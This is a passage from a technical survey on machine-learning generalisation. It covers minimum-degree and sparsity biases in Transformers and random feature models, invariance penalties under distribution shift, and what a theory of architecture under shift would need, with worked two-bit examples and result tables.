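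A third measure of simplicity is sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output at a given input. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that when inputs are long enough, a randomly initialised Transformer has at least one input at which no flip changes the output, and reports that this bias persists after training. The function that returns the first bit has no such input, because flipping that bit always changes the output. The theory therefore predicts that Transformers cannot effectively learn this function on long inputs, although its degree is only 1.

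### Inputs with more than two values

The minimum-degree rule is even less reliable when the inputs are not bits. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, repeated the task of learning x₁x₂ when at least one of the two inputs is 1, but allowed each input to be −1, 0 or 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. With a moderate learning rate, the Transformer instead settled close to a polynomial of degree 4,

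(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2.

On these inputs the polynomial equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is a simple rule despite its degree.

| Unseen input (x₁, x₂) | True value | Minimum-degree interpolator | Polynomial learned by the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) or (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The coefficients had still not settled after six million steps at the lower learning rate, which had produced the minimum-degree answer for bits, but the product x₁x₂ seemed likely to dominate. The Transformer did follow the minimum-degree rule on an easier task, where the true function was constant and one input was fixed.

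Random feature models can fail to generalise even when the true function is constant. Suppose that the true function is 1, that x₁ = 1 throughout training, and that every other input takes at least three values. With the nonlinearity (1 + z)², Pushkin and colleagues prove that the model converges to 0.6 + 0.4x₁, which gives 0.2 instead of 1 at x₁ = −1. If the other inputs were all ±1, their squares would equal 1, so the squares in (1 + z)² would add up to a constant that the model could use with small weights. With more values, those squares vary and the model has to cancel them, so fitting a constant takes weights about as large as fitting x₁. In simulations with 15 inputs, the weight on x₁ was 0.43 for ReLU and 0.01 for a sigmoid.

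Two changes make the rule hold again for random features. One is to make the random weights very small, which works for any real inputs if the nonlinearity is a polynomial with no missing powers. The model then finds a function of the lowest possible degree, though not always the simplest one. The other is to encode each category as a point on the unit circle in the complex plane. Four categories would become 1, i, −1 and −i instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two categories would become +1 and −1. Both encodings carry the same information, but the model can learn a different function from each.

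### Architectures that change what counts as low degree

An architecture can have a similar effect by transforming its inputs. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a random feature model that first projects the input onto chosen directions, and proves that this model minimises degree in the projected coordinates.

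If the true function is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ = 1 throughout training, the training labels equal 4x₁ + 3, which is also the minimum-degree interpolator. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, this interpolator gives 7, but the true value is 1. If the model receives only the combination u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the linear function of u that fits the data is 5u, which equals the true function everywhere. In Chen and colleagues' version of the example, the model also receives the perpendicular direction, 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. The lowest-degree fit is then 4x₁ + 3 again, contrary to what they state, so the benefit comes from discarding a direction, not from rotating the inputs. The designer must know in advance which direction to keep.

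Position embeddings are a more practical case. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified attention layer in which the weight between two positions depends only on where they are. With absolute embeddings, the weights between positions beyond the training length stay at zero, so the model cannot use those positions. With relative embeddings, all pairs of positions the same distance apart share one weight. Training on strings of length five fixes the weights for distances 0 to 4. The model is correct on longer strings exactly when the layer can represent the true function and that function uses no distance greater than 4.

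In one experiment, a Transformer with relative embeddings learned to copy strings of lengths 1 to 5 but failed on lengths 6 to 10. The distance from a symbol to its copy grows with the length of the string, so distance alone does not identify the symbol to copy. A Transformer with a modified embedding that could represent distances from markers such as the equals sign succeeded.

### When a sparse rule transfers

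A preference for rules that use few features gives another way to choose between perfect fits. Aaronson and colleagues prove when such a rule transfers to a new distribution. They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. Suppose that the true rule f is k-sparse, and let V be the VC dimension of the allowed rules on k features. After

m = C · (V + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

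training examples, where C is a constant, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Every k-sparse rule h that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε on every target distribution that preserves the joint distribution of the features used by f or h. The other features can change in any way.

The term k log n accounts for not knowing which features matter, and it grows slowly with n. If k = 3 and any rule on three binary features is allowed, V is 8. Going from a thousand features to a million then raises V + k log n from 29 to 49, which requires only about 1.7 times as many examples.

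The proof relies on the fact that whether f and h disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in source and target, the probability of disagreement is also the same, and the usual theorem for matching distributions bounds that probability. This condition concerns only the learned rule and the true one, whereas the Ben-David bound has to cover every pair of rules in the class.

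A learned rule can fail on the target even if the features of the true rule keep their training distribution. For example, the rule "cat XOR pixel" fails on yellow-pixel photos even if cats and dogs are as common as before. A learned rule can also fail if only its own features keep their distribution. Suppose the true rule is x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in training. Training may then produce the rule x₂, which would be wrong on a target where x₁ changes independently, even if x₂ keeps its distribution.

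Checking each feature separately can miss a change in the features' joint distribution. In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, shape and colour are each evenly split between their two values in both training and test data, but they agree in 67.5% of the pooled training examples and only 30% of the test examples.

Aaronson and colleagues also give a version for noisy labels and approximate overlap. If any sufficiently likely event involving the relevant features is at least r times as likely in the source as in the target, the target error is at most

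(opt + λ*)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest error that any sparse rule achieves on the source. For noisy labels, the relevant features are those of the learned rule and of the rule that achieves the joint error λ*. For Coloured MNIST, colour gives opt = 0.15 and shape gives λ* = 0.5. Shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of training examples and 70% of test examples, so r is 0.46 and the bound is about 1.4, which gives no protection. Since shape and colour are both single features, sparsity gives no reason to prefer shape.

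A user with unlabelled target data could check whether the features used by the learned rule have the same joint distribution as in training. Checking the full condition would require knowing which features the true rule uses.

### From features to directions

Sparsity depends on the choice of features. If the cat and dog photos came with the features "pixel" and "cat XOR pixel", the rule "cat" would need both, while its rival would need only one. Aaronson and colleagues trace this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. "Green" is simpler only for someone who does not already treat "grue" as a basic concept. Aaronson and colleagues respond by assuming that the world comes with distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels.

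A weaker assumption allows rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few features. A k-subspace junta has the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix that reduces the n inputs to k linear combinations. A rule based on the average brightness of 1,000 pixels is not sparse, because it uses every pixel, but it is a subspace junta with k = 1. The theorem needs little change. Source and target must have the same joint distribution over all the combinations used by the true rule or the learned one, which span at most 2k dimensions. They may differ arbitrarily in perpendicular directions. The guarantee is now independent of rotations of the input, but it does not resolve Goodman's puzzle, because XOR is not a linear change of coordinates.

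With this extra freedom, the required sample can grow in proportion to n instead of log n. Linear thresholds on any three of 1,000 features have a VC dimension of at most 223 by Aaronson and colleagues' bound, while those in an arbitrary direction have a VC dimension of at least 1,000, even with k = 1.

The VC dimension can even become infinite. Let g(z) be 1 when the whole-number part of z is odd and 0 when it is even. This single function has VC dimension 0, but applying it to projections onto every possible direction can produce any labelling of the points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along one axis. To label the first three points 1, 0, 1, choose a direction whose cosine with the axis is 0.625, or 0.101 in binary. The projections are 1.25, 2.5 and 5, whose whole-number parts are odd, even and odd. Aaronson and colleagues exclude such cases by building g from a fixed number of polynomial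 inequalities of limited degree. The VC dimension is then finite and, for fixed k, at most proportional to n. ReLU networks used as classifiers meet this condition.

### Whether training finds a sparse rule

The sparsity theorem applies to any sparse rule that fits the data, but Aaronson and colleagues leave explicit algorithms for finding one as an open problem. This matters for neural networks, which usually receive every feature and may give all of them some weight. If a network depends on all n features, then k = n, and the theorem applies only if the whole input distribution stays the same.

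The results on minimum degree partly answer the question for random features. When a feature never varies in training, the minimum-degree interpolator does not depend on it, so low degree and sparsity lead to the same choice. The choices differ when features duplicate each other. Suppose the true function is x₁ and x₂ equals x₁ throughout training. The sparsest fits are x₁ and x₂, but the minimum-degree interpolator is (x₁ + x₂)/2, because splitting a coefficient equally between two features halves the sum of squared coefficients. By Abbe and colleagues' theorem, gradient descent on a random feature model with a suitable nonlinearity converges to this average rather than to a sparse rule. The average gives 0 whenever the two features differ.

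Penalising the absolute sizes of a model's weights can produce sparsity directly, because it pushes many weights to exactly zero. Aaronson and colleagues used this penalty, at varying strengths, to train a linear classifier to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on Texans. The accuracies below count the two income classes equally.

| Features with non-zero weight | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
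|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 features, while accuracy in California hardly changed beyond that point. Aaronson and colleagues note that this does not test their theorem, because they measured shifts in individual features rather than in the joint distribution, and do not know which features the true rule uses. The number of features cannot fully explain the drop in Texas, because a weaker penalty also allows larger weights, and accuracy there fell from 79.0% to 77.3% in a step that added only about one feature.

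For neural networks without such a penalty, the learned function depends on the architecture. Abbe and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient descent favours sparse solutions in simple models, including diagonal linear networks. Neither they nor Aaronson and colleagues prove that a convolutional network or a Transformer trained by gradient descent finds a rule that depends on few features or few directions.

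## What a theory of architecture under distribution shift would need

None of the theorems so far predicts how badly a network with a given architecture, trained on several environments, could do in a new one. Results on invariance allow the predictor to be almost any function, and results on architecture mostly assume that the labelling rule stays fixed.

### The missing problem

Let A be an architecture, meaning a family of functions together with a distribution for the initial weights. Let T be a training rule, which covers the objective, the optimiser and the stopping time. Training environments P₁, …, P_m supply samples S₁, …, S_m, and 𝒬 is the set of target distributions that might occur. Training produces a predictor f̂ = T(A, S₁, …, S_m). The problem is to predict

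E[ max R_Q(f̂) over all Q in 𝒬 ],

where E averages over the samples and the initial weights.

The maximum is the usual worst-case risk. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), for example, define it for any function f in *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, whereas f̂ is the function that the architecture and training rule produce. As the cats-and-dogs example of Aaronson and colleagues showed, success can depend on which function training selects from several that fit the training data perfectly. Both the architecture and the training rule affect this choice. For example, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) attributes greater robustness to the learning rate.

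### A kernel on two bits

A small example shows how far kernel theory gets with this problem. The calculation, like the later ones on the same two bits, is not taken from the literature. Pool the two-bit environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) in equal parts, and use the kernel

k(x, x′) = s·x₁x₁′ + c·x₂x₂′,

where x₁ is the shape bit and x₂ the colour bit. Its predictors have the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Nothing is lost by using linear functions, because the mean label changes sign when both bits do, and every function of two bits with that property is linear. If s is very large, the shape weight is effectively free, and kernel ridge regression with n examples minimises

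½ · average squared error + ½ r·w₂², with r = λ/(nc).

In the pooled data, the label has a correlation of 0.5 with shape and 0.7 with colour, and the two bits have a correlation of 0.35 with each other. The weights therefore solve w₁ + 0.35w₂ = 0.5 and 0.35w₁ + (1 + r)w₂ = 0.7.

| r | w₁ (shape) | w₂ (colour) | Training loss | Loss at (0.25, 0.9) | Accuracy at (0.25, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
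| 0 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.218 | 0.985 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.263 | 0.598 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.348 | 0.409 | 75% |
| Invariant predictor | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% |

A kernel can suppress colour, but the pooled training loss favours r = 0. The suppression also fades as data accumulate. With λ = 9 and c = 0.001, r falls from 9 at 1,000 examples to 0.009 at a million. Ignoring sampling error, the predictor starts to follow colour at about 17,000 examples, and its test accuracy drops from 75% to 10%. With no penalty, or with unlimited data, the kernel's scaling has no effect.

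Pooling the environments discards information about how their losses differ. At r = 0, the loss is 0.167 in one environment and 0.269 in the other. At r = 9, the two losses are 0.344 and 0.352. A training rule that penalised the gap between the losses could favour a higher r.

The formal problem and this example suggest six requirements for a theory:

1. The possible targets include environments in which the relation between features and label has changed.
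2. The data model keeps the training environments separate.
3. The analysis can handle invariance penalties, including ones that are not convex.
4. Features can change during training.
5. Test inputs can lie outside the training support.
6. Predictions differ between architectures, and experiments can test them.

### Changing label relations

A theory of architecture under distribution shift would need to cover more than covariate shift, where only the input distribution changes. Ahuja and colleagues showed that ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor under covariate shift, so a theory restricted to it could not explain when an invariance penalty is useful. Recent work on representations still adopts this restriction. *Contextures* (2025), a theory of what foundation models learn, assumes a fixed data distribution. Its chapter on shift allows only the input distribution to change and mainly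 studies changes in the mix of subpopulations.

*Large Learning Rates* gives a broader definition, in which the distribution of the spurious features given the label can change while that of the other features stays the same. The two-bit environments fit this definition.

A definition of this kind must also specify how far the spurious part can move. Suppose that β, the probability that colour disagrees with the label, always lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Least squares at β = 0.2 then guarantees a loss of at most 0.264, so the invariant predictor, with a loss of 0.375, is a poor choice. If β can also be 0.5, colour is pure noise in that environment and no predictor can guarantee a loss below 0.375, so the invariant predictor has the lowest possible worst-case loss. The training data are identical in both situations, so they cannot determine which predictor is right.

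*Moment Alignment* (2025) divides the assumptions in the literature into causal graphs, which model how the data arise, and explicit types of shift, such as covariate or label shift. It notes that these assumptions are sufficient for provable generalisation but not necessary. A joint theory could therefore start from a weaker condition, as long as it still limits how bad the worst target can be.

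### Separate environments in a kernel model

To cover several environments, the error formula for kernel regression would need a separate overlap matrix and set of true coefficients for each one.

Liu and colleagues come closest to combining kernels with environments. Their method, KerHRM, starts from pooled data without environment labels and uses the neural tangent kernel to turn a network into a linear model, whose features are the derivatives that define the kernel. There are far more weights than examples, so the method keeps only the strongest combinations of these features. It then repeats four steps:

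1. It splits the data into groups that serve as environments.
2. It fits a linear model on the features, with a penalty on differences between the groups' loss gradients.
3. It trains the network on its ordinary loss, with a penalty that steers the change in its outputs towards the direction found in the second step.
4. It removes that direction from the features used for grouping, so that the next split depends more on what varies.

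The grouping works by fitting several regressions from the remaining features to the label and assigning each example to one that predicts its label well. For instance, examples whose colour agrees with the label could end up in one group and examples whose colour disagrees with it in another.

Architecture affects this method because a convolutional network and a fully connected one have different derivatives and so different features. But the features stay fixed, and the theory does not give the resulting test error. Liu and colleagues prove worst-case optimality only for the most informative representation that is invariant across all possible environments, and the training environments may not be enough to find it.

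### Penalties that theory can analyse

Ridge regression is tractable partly because its objective is convex, with a single minimum. The IRMv1 penalty is not convex, even for the linear predictors above. It is zero for the predictor 0 and for 0.5x₁, but for 0.25x₁, halfway between them, it is 0.0039 in each environment. A convex function cannot be zero at two points and positive in between. The result of training can therefore depend on the starting point.

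The penalty also interacts with the architecture. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) studies graph networks on tasks where labels depend on features gathered over a certain number of steps between neighbours. If the lower layers learn to use a different number of steps, IRMv1 may leave some weight on spurious features, even under covariate shift. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that when the training environments are similar and spurious features give a low loss, those features can nearly satisfy the IRMv1 constraint. In the extreme case, a model that interpolates the training data exactly has zero penalty.

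Liu and colleagues avoid the lack of convexity in the linear part of their method. They penalise the variance of the loss gradient across environments, and for the squared loss this gradient is linear in the weights. On the two bits, with the true environments known, the penalty is proportional to

(1 − w₁/2)² + w₂²/4.

This is convex but is zero only at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. A strong penalty therefore removes colour but makes the shape weight four times too large. The lowest test loss at any penalty strength is about 0.61, which is better than ERM's 0.985 but far from 0.375.

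Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, use a penalty with the right minimum. Alongside the predictor g, they train one "tester" network per environment to predict the remaining error, Y − g(X), from the inputs that g uses. If the tester is as good as possible, the penalty becomes

½ Σₑ Eₑ[ (g(X) − Eₑ[Y | inputs used by g])² ].

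This penalty is zero only if g gives the correct mean label in every environment. Any useful predictor based on colour has a positive penalty, because the mean label given the colour differs between the environments. If the penalty has weight γ, the objective averaged over the two environments is 0.218 + 0.0057γ for the best predictor that uses both bits and 0.375 for 0.5x₁. Once γ exceeds about 27, the method selects 0.5x₁ exactly. With the kernel penalty r, it reaches 0.5x₁ only in the limit.

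Gu and colleagues prove a guarantee for ReLU networks with finite samples. Their main condition on the environments is that if adding some inputs to the invariant ones would bias the regression, the mean label given those inputs must differ between at least two environments. Two environments can be enough. The root-mean-square error then falls as fast as if the invariant inputs were known in advance, up to logarithmic factors. For a function whose hardest component combines three inputs and has two bounded derivatives, the rate is n^(−2/7). Once the sample is large enough, the rate does not depend on how complicated the spurious relations are.

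This is a strong result about neural networks when the relation between inputs and labels changes, but it covers only the selection of inputs. In Coloured MNIST, a network can ignore colour by adding the red and green channels, but it cannot do so by selecting a subset of the pixel values. The theorem also assumes that the optimisation problem is solved exactly, although finding an invariant subset is NP-hard in general. In practice, Gu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice of inputs with a smooth random approximation, and train the predictor by gradient descent and the testers by gradient ascent. The bound depends on architecture only through the depth and width of a fully connected network, so it does not cover convolution.

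### Features that change during training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent on data from the two-bit environments. Each input has two patches. One contains the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, each with a random sign that agrees with the label as often as the corresponding bit does. The other contains Gaussian noise. The network applies the same trained filters to both patches.

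They prove that ERM learns both features but learns colour faster at every step if colour is the better predictor on average. At the start of training, when the weights are tiny, each feature grows in proportion to its correlation with the label, which is 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour, so colour grows faster. This helps explain why ERM often fails in new environments even though retraining only the last layer on unbiased data can produce a good classifier from the same features.

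A network trained from scratch with IRMv1, by contrast, does not learn new features, as Chen and colleagues prove. One possible reason is that the penalty is zero at the predictor 0 and rises on the way to the invariant predictor, so a strong penalty can hold a network near its small initial output. This would also explain why the final performance of invariance methods depends heavily on how long ERM training lasts before the penalty begins. Chen and colleagues' remedy repeatedly separates the examples the network gets right from those it gets wrong, then trains it to learn from the second group without forgetting the first. In their experiments on Coloured MNIST and six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts, this improved the results of several invariance methods.

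Their analysis combines environments, an invariance penalty and feature learning, so it is the nearest existing approach to the joint problem. However, the main theorem on ERM assumes a linear activation, which makes the network a linear function of the sum of its two input patches. Convolution therefore has little effect on what the network can learn.

A more general description of feature learning comes from Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, who study a two-layer network with d Gaussian inputs. The labels depend on a single direction w*, plus noise. The first layer takes one large gradient step, and ridge regression on fresh data then fits the second layer. Lobo and colleagues prove that the kernel after the step is approximately

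k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^½x, Γ^½x′), with Γ = uI + v·w*w*ᵀ,

where k₀ is the kernel before the step, and the numbers u and v depend on the step size, the width and the data. In effect, the network stretches its inputs along w* and then compares them with the old kernel. For ReLU networks, if μ is the old eigenvalue of a linear function, the new one is uμ + v/(4d) along w* and uμ in every perpendicular direction. In a simulation with 300 inputs, the error of a trained network approached that of the stretched kernel as the sample grew, although the kernel had been given w* and the network had to find it.

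The second stage uses a fixed kernel, so the error formula for shifted test inputs could in principle apply to it. Changes in how labels relate to inputs are harder to include. The gradient step points approximately along the average of the label times the input. For the pooled two-bit data this average is (0.5, 0.7), so the same mechanism would stretch colour more than shape, the opposite of what the penalty r does. The theorem covers only Gaussian inputs, so it does not prove this for the two-bit data. Computed separately for each environment, the averages are (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.6), which differ only in the colour entry. A joint theory would have to describe how a training rule could use that difference to change the kernel.

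### Test inputs outside the support

A symmetry need not be exact to carry a guarantee beyond the training support. Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025), in *LieAugmenter*, consider a target produced by applying a known transformation g to every source input. If the transformation leaves the labels unchanged, as in most image classification, their bound is

R_target(f) ≤ R_source(f) + L · E|f(gX) − f(X)|,

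where L limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. The proof takes one step: replacing f(gX) by f(X) turns the target loss into the source loss, and costs at most L times the difference. The source and target supports need not overlap. Anyone who knows g can estimate the last term by transforming unlabelled source inputs.

The bound can also cover a change in the label relation. Reversing the colour bit in the environment (0.25, 0.1) produces the environment (0.25, 0.9), and the last term becomes L · 2|w₂|. The bound is 0.51 for r = 9, where the actual loss is 0.41, and 2.43 for r = 0, where the actual loss is 0.985. A network built to ignore colour has w₂ = 0, so its source and target losses are equal.

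The difficulty is knowing g. Santos-Escriche and colleagues try to learn it together with the network. Their method applies candidate transformations to the training inputs and adjusts both the transformations and the network so that the original labels remain correct. It can find only transformations reachable in small steps, such as rotations. Flipping a bit is a single jump, so the method could not find the transformation that matters in the two-bit example.

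### Predictions that an experiment could refute

Santos-Escriche and colleagues also ran a test whose result a theory of architecture should predict. They trained networks on digits rotated by up to 90° in either direction and tested them on all other angles. One network, a GCNN, had an architecture designed to be invariant to rotations by multiples of 90°. The others were plain convolutional networks that differed in the rotated copies added during training. Augerino+ and LieGAN are earlier methods for discovering symmetries. The symmetry error measures how much a network's outputs change when the image is rotated.

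| Method | Accuracy at unseen angles | Symmetry error |
|---|---|---|
| No added rotations | 55.2% | 7.19 |
| GCNN | 55.6% | 5.78 |
| Augerino+ | 57.7% | 3.97 |
| LieAugmenter | 90.8% | 3.26 |
| LieGAN | 91.6% | 5.82 |
| Added rotations of every angle | 99.1% | 3.87 |

The GCNN's result is surprising because turning the training range by 180° gives exactly the unseen angles, so a network invariant to half-turns would be about as accurate there as on the training angles. The same architecture reached 96.8% when training and testing both covered every angle. Some part of the network as implemented must have broken the symmetry, and the network's symmetry error is indeed well above zero. A theory that assumed the intended invariance would have badly overestimated accuracy on the unseen angles.

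The measured symmetry error does not reliably show which method will generalise better. LieGAN has a higher symmetry error than Augerino+ but is 34 points more accurate at the unseen angles. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is an upper limit and also depends on the source risk, but the bound's main term ranked these two methods in the wrong order.

A more decisive experiment would fix the environments, objective and tuning budget, vary only the architecture, and compare the results with a ranking derived from the theory beforehand. It could start with the two-branch network of Kamath and colleagues, on which IRMv1 failed more clearly than on a standard network. Experiments could also test the assumption of Fukuchi and colleagues that larger pre-trained models need simpler adapters, though their theory does not directly cover LoRA, a popular method that adds small trainable corrections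 to many layers.

### Whether a general theory is the right aim

Some researchers doubt that a general theory could provide the most important assumption, the set of possible targets. Zhao argues that OOD theory should state, test and exploit assumptions about particular shifts rather than search for a method that withstands every shift. If the set of targets is too narrow, a guarantee may not cover the shift that occurs. Zhao suggests defining the set by hospitals, time periods or user groups, for example, and treats data collection as part of the theorem because the training environments have to vary the right factors.

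*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) similarly says that the right size of the set is often unclear and that roboticists working on applications should address the question. A warehouse robot and a delivery robot may use the same vision network but face very different changes in lighting and weather.

This is a good argument against a universal guarantee. The two-bit example supports it, since the best predictor depends on whether β can reach 0.5, and no property of the network or the training data determines that. But the argument is weaker against the problem stated above, which takes the set of targets 𝒬 as input. Engineers who know what might change still need to know whether a convolutional network or a Transformer would perform better, and how many environments each would need. A theory could answer those questions in general form, with 𝒬 chosen separately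 for each application.

Users can sometimes check their choice of 𝒬 before relying on a model. Zhao describes recent work on "testable learning", in which the learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data and must either return a low-risk predictor or reject the target sample. In the two-bit example, such a test could detect the shift to (0.25, 0.9), because shape and colour agree much less often there than in training. It would miss a shift that changed only the labels.
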